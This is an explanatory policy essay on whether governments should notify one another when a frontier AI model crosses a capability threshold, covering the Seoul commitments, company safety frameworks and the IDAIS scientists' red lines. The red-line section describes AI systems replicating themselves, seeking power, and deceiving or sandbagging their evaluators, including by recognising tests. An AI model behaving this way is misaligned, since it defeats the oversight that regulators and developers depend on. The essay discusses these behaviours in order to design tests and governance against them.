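# Warning other states when an AI model shows dangerous or unexpected capabilities

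## What it would mean to warn other states about a model's capabilities

States warn one another about many dangers that begin on their own territory, such as nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. If a company finds, before anyone has been harmed, that its AI model can do something dangerous or far more than anyone expected, should the government of that country tell other governments?

### Models, tests and thresholds

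The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a similar definition. The earlier *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) counted only models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The first definition works better here because it leaves open whether a given model is dangerous enough to report, which is the question in dispute.

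A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unaided. Most such abilities also have peaceful uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help people fix those flaws or exploit them.

To find out what a model can do, developers and outside testers run capability evaluations, usually before release. For a cyber evaluation, they might build a copy of a company's network with known weaknesses, give the model a command line and a goal, and repeat the exercise often enough to estimate a success rate. The result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing time that testers use to draw out the most a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues listed techniques that can improve a model after its release, such as further training on specialised data,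 instructions to reason step by step, access to a calculator or search engine, and automatic searches for better prompts. A test can therefore show that a model has a capability, but a failed test is weak evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. Nor can anyone test every task that a general-purpose model might be good at.

A capability threshold is a preset level of capability at which a developer or regulator must take action, such as adding safeguards or holding back a release. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments and companies pledged to set thresholds for severe risks. Koessler and colleagues compare capability thresholds with two alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations in a class with "systemic risk".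 That number is easy to check, even early in development, but it is a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold limits the harm itself. American aviation guidance, for example, limits the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably enough to depend on such a limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

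Two governments can agree that a model passed a test and still disagree about how dangerous it is, because the danger also depends on who can get the model and how well its likely targets can defend themselves.

A red line marks a behaviour or capability that no AI system should have, whatever the safeguards. It is stricter than an ordinary threshold, beyond which a developer may continue once it has better protections in place. An early-warning threshold can be set below the red line to show that a model may be close to it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper about a government-led effort to build very advanced AI, applies the same idea to reporting. It says the duty to report a capability should begin below the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable, and well below it while the project is still working out where its thresholds belong.

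### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger is a finding or event that obliges or prompts a state to warn others. A notification is the message one government sends another to report that a trigger has occurred.

One possible trigger for a warning is a model crossing a threshold set in advance. States can agree on the test and the threshold before there is a particular model to argue about. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) likens tests tied to thresholds to tripwires rather than forecasts, because nobody has to predict when a model will cross the threshold, only decide beforehand what happens when it does. The drawback is that these tests cover only the dangers that someone thought of.

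Another possible trigger is a capability jump, a gain in capability larger than a stated baseline (a forecast or trend) predicted. The baseline might use a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human and still be one the model completes at a stated success rate. A horizon far above the trend of earlier models would then count as a jump. Anderljung and colleagues gave a reason to expect such surprises. Overall performance had tended to improve smoothly as developers added data and computing power, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Persian, seemed to appear quite suddenly. Other researchers dispute that these skills appear suddenly. Even if skills improve smoothly, somebody has to choose the trend line, and the same result can be a surprise under one choice and expected under another.

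A model may reach a dangerous level of capability in the very month that everyone predicted, while another may exceed forecasts in mathematics without coming near any dangerous level. If warned about the second model, other governments would mainly learn that they have less time than they had assumed.

The remaining trigger is an incident, meaning something an AI system has done in the world rather than something a test shows it could do. Incidents are the easier case because they have a date, usually a victim, and often computer records, and the victim may already know. The United States and China chose incidents as the subject of the channel they agreed to in September 2026. A notification after an incident comes too late for whoever was harmed, which is the main reason to consider the earlier triggers. A test can also become an incident if the model reaches systems outside the test.

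### The path of a warning

In an invented example, a developer in State A plans to release a new model in six weeks. In late testing, the model breaks into a simulated corporate network on its own, which crosses the cyber threshold in the developer's safety policy. It has attacked nobody and has not left the developer's computers. State B is an ally of State A and has its own testing institute. State C is a rival whose developers are some months behind, as far as anyone in State A knows.

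For State B or State C to learn of this, the testers have to tell the company's management, the management has to tell the government of State A, and that government has to tell a foreign government, which must then reach the people who can act on the finding. Any of these steps can fail, and the process may never start if the testers never got the model to show the ability.

A company that knows its model has a dangerous capability still has reasons to keep quiet. It may fear that its trade secrets will leak or that the release will be delayed. Telling a government can lead to delay. OpenAI presented the capabilities of GPT-5.6 to the American government before launch and then, at the government's request, limited the first release to a small group of vetted partners, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported in June 2026. An executive order that month had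 already set up a voluntary framework under which developers may offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to disclose their approach to safety and to report incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), but State A's developer has had no incident to report. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues for mandatory reporting of capabilities too. Without it, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew the model existed.

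Once the report reaches the government, someone there has to be responsible for responding to it. Mengesha and colleagues argue that states need to settle who will act, and with what authority and expertise, well before a model crosses a capability threshold. They add that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Officials in State A would therefore have only the company's word that its model had crossed a threshold the company itself had set. It helps that the report concerns cyber capabilities. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an online publication on security policy, the structures for sharing information about cyber threats are more developed, while no mechanism between government and industry is ready for biological risks.

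Sharing between governments can fail even when they are close allies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relayed a report by Politico. An unnamed official said Washington wanted to secure American systems first. The account rests partly on that official, but AISI's director confirmed to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Anthropic's latest model. It had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Even if State A withheld a model, it could still tell State B what the developer had found, though State B would be unable to check it.

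### What a trigger has to settle

An agreement to warn other states would need to specify which findings require a warning, how certain they must be, how soon the warning is due, who receives it, and how much detail it includes. A public warning from 2026 dealt with these points loosely. On 22 June, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said they expected frontier models to exceed industry's expectations in cyber attack and defence. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The warning was a forecast addressed to everybody, and it cited no test result.

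State A would have to be more exact. State B and State C may have no equivalent of its developer's cyber threshold, so a notification that the model "passed the threshold" would tell them little unless the governments had agreed on a test. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* asks for the same precision within a single project, with a list of the exact capabilities that developers must report and the evaluations that detect them.

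Becoming more certain before warning other states takes time. If the model broke into the simulated network in two attempts out of fifty, State A could warn them immediately and risk a false alarm, or ask a second team to repeat the test and lose one or two of its six weeks. If it sends too many false alarms, recipients will stop reading its warnings. But requiring near-proof can lead to disputes. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, where disagreement over thresholds, or over whether the world had crossed them, blocked joint action.

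The deadline needs a starting point, which could be the first worrying result, its confirmation, or the decision to release the model. The choice matters because capabilities spread. Anderljung and colleagues collected early cases. In one, DeepMind had a language model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after GPT-3 was announced. In another, users posted the parameters of Meta's LLaMA online within about a week of its restricted release. An open-weight model, one whose parameters are published so that anyone can run it, cannot be recalled once it is released. If State A's developer plans an open-weight release, a warning that comes afterwards loses most of its value.

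State A can tell its allies, its rivals, or everyone. Telling only State B takes less effort and is easier to keep secret, but companies in State C may run much of the same software, and attackers who break into those companies can use that access to reach systems in other states.

The least detailed warning would say only that a model has passed a cyber test. A fuller one would add the type of attack, the score and the methods of elicitation, and the most detailed would also describe the software flaws the model found. The most detailed warnings would be the most useful to defenders, and also to any attacker who saw them. The Five Eyes agencies gave little detail and, as Hindustan Times' *AI-powered cyber threats are months away, not years* noted, named no company or model. Governments can also reveal a good deal without notifying anyone. TechCentral reported that, ten days before the Five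 Eyes statement, Washington had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models on national security grounds. Any foreign ministry could draw conclusions about the models' capabilities from that order.

### The case for warning and the case against

Those who favour warning point out that hospitals, banks and power companies in many countries depend on the same software. Six weeks is enough time to patch some of it, watch more closely for intrusions and rehearse a response. The Five Eyes agencies urged similar steps, including faster patching, tighter access controls and less needless exposure to the internet, and none of these requires access to the model. A warning is useful even if State A's developer never releases anything, since another developer may reach the same level within months or a thief may take the model. A pilot exercise by Mengesha and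 colleagues offers slight further support. It rated government capabilities against a range of AI crises, and international joint action came near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities, though they treat the ranking as tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities. Reciprocity is another reason to warn, because State A would want to hear from State C if the positions were reversed.

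Opponents of warning other states point out that a warning reveals something about race position, meaning how far a state's AI developers are ahead of or behind their rivals. *The Closing Window* advises governments to track AI progress abroad and to detect when rivals approach dangerous thresholds; a notification would give State C that knowledge without its having to look. State C might then try to steal the model, which Anderljung and colleagues note is feasible before release, or speed up its own programme because it knows the result is achievable. The gravest worry concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little or no human help. A rival that learned of a breakthrough there could expect to fall behind permanently, and might consider a preventive attack, one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. On this view, State A should finish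 repairing its own systems before it tells anyone.

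## The Seoul commitments of 2024: thresholds without a duty to tell other states

In the example above, State A's developer had written a cyber threshold into its safety policy. Most real policies of this kind follow from a promise made in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, alongside the large American developers. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments are voluntary, and no state is a party to them.

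### What the companies promised

The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs, reproduced in full in AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In paragraph I, the companies agree to assess the risks of their models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. In paragraph II, the main promise, each company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close its models are to them. Paragraph III covers safeguards. Under paragraph IV, a company continues developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds, and "in the extreme" it will not develop or deploy the model at all. Paragraphs V and VI cover investment in these methods and who inside the company is responsible for them.

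The words "unless adequately mitigated" affect whether a dangerous capability would prompt a warning. Suppose a developer in State A adds filters that stop customers from using its model to attack networks. The risk may then fall below the intolerable level, leaving the company nothing to report by its own standard. State B would still want to know, because the filters would not stop someone who stole the model, and a customer might get around them. A threshold for warning other states would therefore have to be based on what the model can do without safeguards. The commitments allow companies to define thresholds this way, but also allow them to use estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

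The last two paragraphs cover transparency. In paragraph VII the companies promise to be open with the public about how they carry out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They "should still share" more detailed information that they cannot publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so OpenAI would tell the US government and Zhipu.ai would tell the Chinese government. Paragraph VIII only asks companies to explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in assessing their models.

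The Seoul commitments do not oblige anyone to tell a foreign state. A foreign testing institute might count as a "trusted actor", but the company decides whether to treat it as one. The sharing clause has no deadline and is not triggered by any particular finding. The companies also affirmed that they would "work toward information sharing", without saying with whom. State A's developer could keep all of these promises by telling State A in confidence. State A, which made no such promises, could then stay silent.

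### What the governments promised

The next day, ministers from 27 states and a representative of the European Union adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that two kinds of ability could pose severe risks. One is giving non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, for example when a model deceives people or copies itself without permission. They did not mention cyberattacks, the ability at issue in State A.

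The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* described states as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own statement is weaker. They said they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* remarked at the time on the statement's lack of specificity.

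The ministers did plan to share "best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate" with one another through their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models. Evaluation datasets are the questions and tasks in a test. A government that shares them helps another government run the test, but does not tell it how any particular model scored.

A smaller group of ten states and the EU went a little further. The ten were the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The group endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which calls for cooperation based on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". Their goals included exchanging information on safety tests, according to the news summary *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*. This is the closest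 anyone in Seoul came to one state telling another about a model. In the terms of the example, each state in the group was State B to the others, and State C was not in the group.

China sent representatives to the ministers' session, and the British government said that it took part in the discussion, but it is not on the list of signatories. MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, also reported that China attended but was not part of the agreements. The Chinese government therefore made no promise about thresholds, although one Chinese company promised to set them.

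The ministers' deadline passed. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about sixty states, including China, signed a statement that took note of the Seoul commitments but set no thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 produced a declaration that both the United States and China endorsed, but it was general and voluntary, and it also set no shared thresholds. Companies are therefore left to set thresholds themselves, although Koessler and colleagues had argued in 2024 that regulators are the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is too much.

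### The thresholds the companies wrote

Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores measure companies' written commitments, which may be better or worse than their practice. The criteria come from earlier work by one of the paper's contributors, and young industries tend to score poorly against the standards of older ones.

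Two of the detailed findings directly concern warnings. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody had listed beforehand, so they could easily miss a capability jump in a field they were not watching.

Anthropic's policy shows what the better end of the range looks like. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds:

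- **Known chemical or biological weapons.** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
- **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** The model can stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings.** People rely on the AI system so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
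- **Automated research.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation.

The last of these includes a worked example. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would bring roughly an 81-fold gain, or two ordinary years' progress in one. This threshold is more exact than most, but it still depends on the choice of baseline.

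None of the four covers cyberattacks. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that Anthropic never made cyber operations a formal category. It had only listed them as a capability under assessment, and it removed that reference in February 2026.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber security and AI self-improvement, with two levels in each, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers similar areas and adds harmful manipulation, but a model reaches its cyber level if it gives attackers enough help to cause additional harm "at severe scale". A tester could design an experiment for OpenAI's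 definition fairly directly, but for Google DeepMind's would first have to estimate how many attacks would happen and how much damage they would do.

As of late 2025, none of the twelve published frameworks came from a Chinese company, although Zhipu.ai had promised one in Seoul. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the nearest Chinese equivalent in July 2025, but neither had signed the commitments.

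### Who decides that a model has crossed one

Each company judges the risk itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final judgement and then inform the board. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies documented no senior risk officer and that seven scored zero on internal audit.

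If a model crosses the automated research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from its public risk report that readers cannot judge the conclusions, at least one independent reviewer must read a fuller version and publish comments. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, from sabotage or automated research, than any it has analysed before. Foreign governments could read that analysis, but 30 days is most of the six weeks that State A had, and the company may redact passages to comply with national security restrictions. The policy does not require Anthropic to tell any government that a model has crossed a threshold, although the company plans to share its findings on the most worrying routes to novel weapons with policymakers. Some laws now impose separate reporting duties.

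On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met one of these thresholds, the one for automated research. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus had warned that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected of future models. On 9 November it had published a safety document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both can be true, since one judgement concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is going.

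That kind of trigger is awkward for a foreign ministry, which has no test to repeat because the company crossed the threshold by making a forecast. The news also arrived in a document for investors, and it might have come late. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic conceded in an earlier filing that it had not always noticed at once when its development sped up and might fail to notice in future.

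### Thresholds that move

Anthropic has changed this threshold several times since adding it for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, the lower being a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, in a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached that level, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy and dropped the lower level. It adjusted the remaining level in April and again in July, when it decided not to count AI tools that merely offset a slowdown from other causes. The company acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define.

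If a treaty had required a warning at the lower level, the trigger would have disappeared two weeks after the company admitted that it was having trouble telling whether a model had reached that level.

The February rewrite also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could deploy such a model only once it had the required safeguards in place. The new policy drops the implied promise to pause. Anthropic's main reason is that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. It now promises to delay only in certain cases, for instance when it has a clear lead over competitors, though it says it remains free to pause in others. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes one critic's complaint that the rewrite "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Williams and Freund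 were also worried at first but later took a more favourable view, partly because an escape clause had always made the old promise conditional and partly because the new risk reports disclose more.

The new policy is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul text, in which Anthropic and the other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. But the text also lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic did so. A promise that companies can revise in this way may still be useful to the public, though other governments would be unwise to rely on it.

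Williams and Freund report another reason for the rewrite. Crossing a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. The same problem applies to any scheme for warning other states. If crossing a threshold also meant that Washington had to tell Beijing, the company would have one more reason to find that its model fell just short, and Washington might too.

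### Could company thresholds serve as triggers between states?

If the United States and China agreed to notify each other whenever one of their companies crossed a threshold in its own policy, the United States would report GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at its Critical cyber level in September 2026. It would not report an Anthropic model that was just as good at breaking into networks, because Anthropic has no cyber threshold. China would have nothing to report about a company that had published no thresholds. Each government might then mistake the other's silence for evidence of safety.

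A natural response would be for the two governments to ignore the differences and build common thresholds from whatever the companies already agree on. Some people hoped for this from the start. Yi Zeng, who directs a Chinese centre on long-term AI, welcomed the Seoul commitments and said that thresholds "need to be interoperable". Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, called for international agreement on red lines.

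A common threshold could build on some existing overlap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons, a danger the ministers in Seoul also named. Stelling and colleagues found that a company that adopted the best practice from anywhere among the twelve would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could improve their frameworks without inventing much. However, that figure combines the strengths of different companies, whereas a common threshold has to rest on what they all share. Good scores for governance also raise the figure. On how companies define and measure their thresholds, the best practices combined score only 39 per cent.

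OpenAI and Google DeepMind define even the shared weapons threshold differently. OpenAI asks whether a model helps a novice more than the tools available in 2021 would. Google DeepMind refers to actors with low to medium resources, who may not be novices. A model could meet one definition but not the other, so the governments would have to settle who the hypothetical attacker is and what help that person already has.

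They would then need a test, but in 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, saying that they can miss new dangers and that its most accurate tests change too often. It also admitted that some of its earlier evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. A company that judges all the evidence afresh each time will probably assess its own model better than one that runs a fixed test. But a foreign government cannot check such a judgement, whereas it can check a fixed test if it has access to the model or to trustworthy records of the results.

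For warning other states, the fixed test seems better, provided that governments revise it on a schedule and treat a pass as a reason to talk rather than as proof of danger. Companies could still use their own judgement for their own decisions. The states would control the common threshold, so no company could change it by revising its policy. The threshold would first cover biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks could follow once the companies' definitions were more alike. Automated research would be much harder to include.

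The Seoul commitments leave room for an agreement between states to warn each other. Under paragraph II, a company's thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements" to which its home government is party. If the United States and China agreed on a threshold for warning each other, OpenAI and Zhipu.ai would already have promised to align their own thresholds with it.

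## The scientists' proposals: red lines and emergency agreements in the IDAIS statements

Chinese and Western scientists have been drafting parts of such an agreement since October 2023. They meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of conferences that each end in a signed statement. Two of their proposals are relevant to warnings between states: a list of red lines for AI systems, and a plan for national safety authorities to prepare for emergencies together.

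### Who meets and who signs

Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue: the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao; Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum supports the series and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from companies' AI labs. The scientists have met five times: near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024, in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026.

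The signatories are individuals, so the statements bind no government or company, but some of them work close to government and company decisions. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu.ai, signed in Beijing two months before his company joined the Seoul commitments. ByteDance's head of research also signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice, as did a senior official of Singapore's media and technology regulator.

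Joint signatures matter because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and neither government is likely to accept a rule that looks like an attempt by the other to slow it down. China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul. If experts from both countries can describe a danger in the same words, their governments have at least a starting point for a notification both would understand.

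There is little evidence that the statements influence governments. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who the organisers say were enthusiastic. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang claimed that many governments, including China's, draw on the statements when they write policy, but he is one of the conveners. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecoms agency, also credits unofficial dialogues with informing official negotiations. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "early warning and emergency response systems" for AI, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The phrase resembles wording in the Venice statement, though Xi may have got it elsewhere.

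### The five red lines

At the first meeting, the scientists called for red lines without naming any. Under the Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023), an AI system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, along with every copy. To help governments learn more about the models on their territory, the scientists recommended compulsory registration above a capability threshold. They also wanted developers to give the authorities predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. Officials could then tell when a model had exceeded the predictions. Neither the Beijing nor the Venice statement repeated the proposal for predictions.

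Five months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) listed five red lines, a list the signatories described as non-exhaustive. A test could show that a model had crossed some of these lines much more easily than others.

A system crosses the red line on autonomous replication or improvement if it can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts. Copying is easier to test than improvement. Testers can put a model in a sealed network with a stand-in for its own parameters and some computing credit, and see whether it gets a second copy running unaided. Improvement is harder to test because training a better successor can take months and a great deal of computing power. Testers can set the model parts of the job, such as speeding up a small training run, but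 somebody then has to judge whether a model that can do those parts could do the whole job.

**Power seeking.** No AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This red line concerns conduct rather than ability. The evidence would probably be in computer records, for example of an agent that gave itself administrator rights or opened accounts nobody had asked for. Testers can also leave a password where it would be useful to a model. They learn much less if the model leaves the password alone than if it takes it, because some models can now tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour to suit, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts that Bengio chairs. The word "unduly" also requires a judgement of degree. An agent that takes extra computing time to finish its task has gained a little power, but few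 people would want a foreign ministry to be warned about it.

The Beijing statement's red line on weapon development is that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The natural test is a controlled comparison, in which some people use the model and others use only the internet for planning tasks or for laboratory work with harmless organisms. The difference between the groups measures how much the model helps. Nobody can responsibly test the final steps of making a weapon, so the results are always partial and can be inconclusive. The International AI Safety Report notes that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The Beijing statement doesn't make clear whether that finding would have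 required a warning, because the scientists put no number on "substantially".

**Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". State A's developer has evidence that its model can attack on its own, because the model broke into a simulated network without help. But a simulated company loses no money, so the testers would have to estimate what the same intrusion would cost a real one. Governments could avoid disputes over that estimate by replacing the financial loss with a technical condition, such as taking control of a network of a stated size with stated defences.

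The scientists' red line on deception rules out any system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines. Testers could give a model the same dangerous tasks with and without telling it that a high score will lead to restrictions. If it repeatedly scores lower when told, it is probably hiding what it can do. A model that deceives well enough will still pass, so a test can show that a model has crossed the line but never that it hasn't. A model that hides its abilities also makes the other tests unreliable, so good evidence of deception seems worth a warning even when every other result looks safe.

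### What the scientists proposed in Venice

In Venice the scientists turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) first proposes that each state set up a national authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks on its territory. These authorities would then draw up a global contingency plan together.

Under "Emergency Preparedness Agreements", the authorities would commit to model registration, disclosures, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. Registration is the clearest of these. In Beijing the scientists had already asked states to register models and training runs above a set level of computing power or capability, so that governments would know what existed within their borders and could stop a dangerous model from spreading. The Venice text does not specify what a disclosure contains or who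 receives it. It also does not define a tripwire, which usually means a test result, fixed in advance, that triggers a planned response. The contingency plans would describe that response.

An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that every state adopted at least registration, disclosure and tripwires. Later it might set standards for checking that states enforce their own rules, and states could require compliance for access to their markets. The authorities would remain national, and the proposal gives the body no direct control over any model.

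Early-warning thresholds belong to a separate part of the proposal, the Safety Assurance Framework. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the system is safe. A state could also require independent experts to approve that case before any further training or deployment. Suppose the cyber threshold were one unaided break-in in fifty attempts. State A's model, which broke in twice, would exceed the threshold, and its developer would have to submit a safety case to State A before the release in six weeks.

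An early-warning threshold in the Venice plan alerts the domestic regulator, not other states. The scientists called for disclosures and incident reporting, and wanted the authorities to "convene" and "collaborate", but they never wrote that one state must tell another when a model crosses a threshold or a red line. They came closest when they called for research into methods that would let states check each other's safety claims. These included "declarations of significant training runs", so the scientists evidently expected states to declare such runs one day. Other states would then know that someone was training a large model, but not what the model turned out to be able to do.

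### A rule built from the Venice text

The shortest warning rule that follows from these proposals would roughly require a state's safety authority to tell the other states' authorities, through the international body, when it learns that a model on its territory has passed an agreed early-warning threshold. It would have to do so before the developer trains the model further or deploys it.

| Part of the rule | Basis in the Venice statement |
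|---|---|
| The authority learns of the result | Stated: states require regular testing and independent audits, and developers answer to a domestic authority |
| The states have agreed on the threshold | Partly stated: states should make their frameworks comparable and recognise one another's |
| Passing the threshold creates a duty | Stated, but the duty is the developer's, and it is owed at home |
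| The authority tells other states | Inference from "disclosures" and the global contingency plan |
| The message goes through the international body | Inference: the body convenes the authorities, but has no stated role in passing on findings |
| The message comes before further training or deployment | Inference: a state may hold a model at this point for expert approval |

The most important duty that can be fairly inferred from the Venice text is the duty to tell other states, since national authorities can hardly carry out a joint plan against a catastrophic risk that only one of them knows about. But a government could accept everything in the text and maintain that the plan begins only with an incident. Negotiators who want earlier warnings would have to make the duty explicit.

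Even then, the rule would not cover a capability jump that was far from any red line. State A would also lose the ability to choose whom to tell. The Chinese signatures suggest that a rival such as State C might belong to the international body, in which case it would receive the same message as State B.

### Too vague, or crossed already?

*Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, Al-Sibai's article for the news site Futurism, welcomed the Venice proposals but called them "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might come about. This criticism applies more strongly to the Beijing red lines, because the words "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently" leave the decision to whoever interprets the evidence. A government that did not want to send a warning could nearly always find that the loss was not serious or that the help was not substantial.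 The signatories knew the lines were unfinished and asked for methods to make them testable before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one.

Some of the red lines may already have been crossed. In Shanghai, sixteen months later, the scientists wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) observed that earlier IDAIS statements had placed such risks largely in the future. Whether any system has crossed the red line on deception depends on what "consistently" means. If current models have already crossed a line, other governments would learn very little from a warning that the next model has crossed it too.

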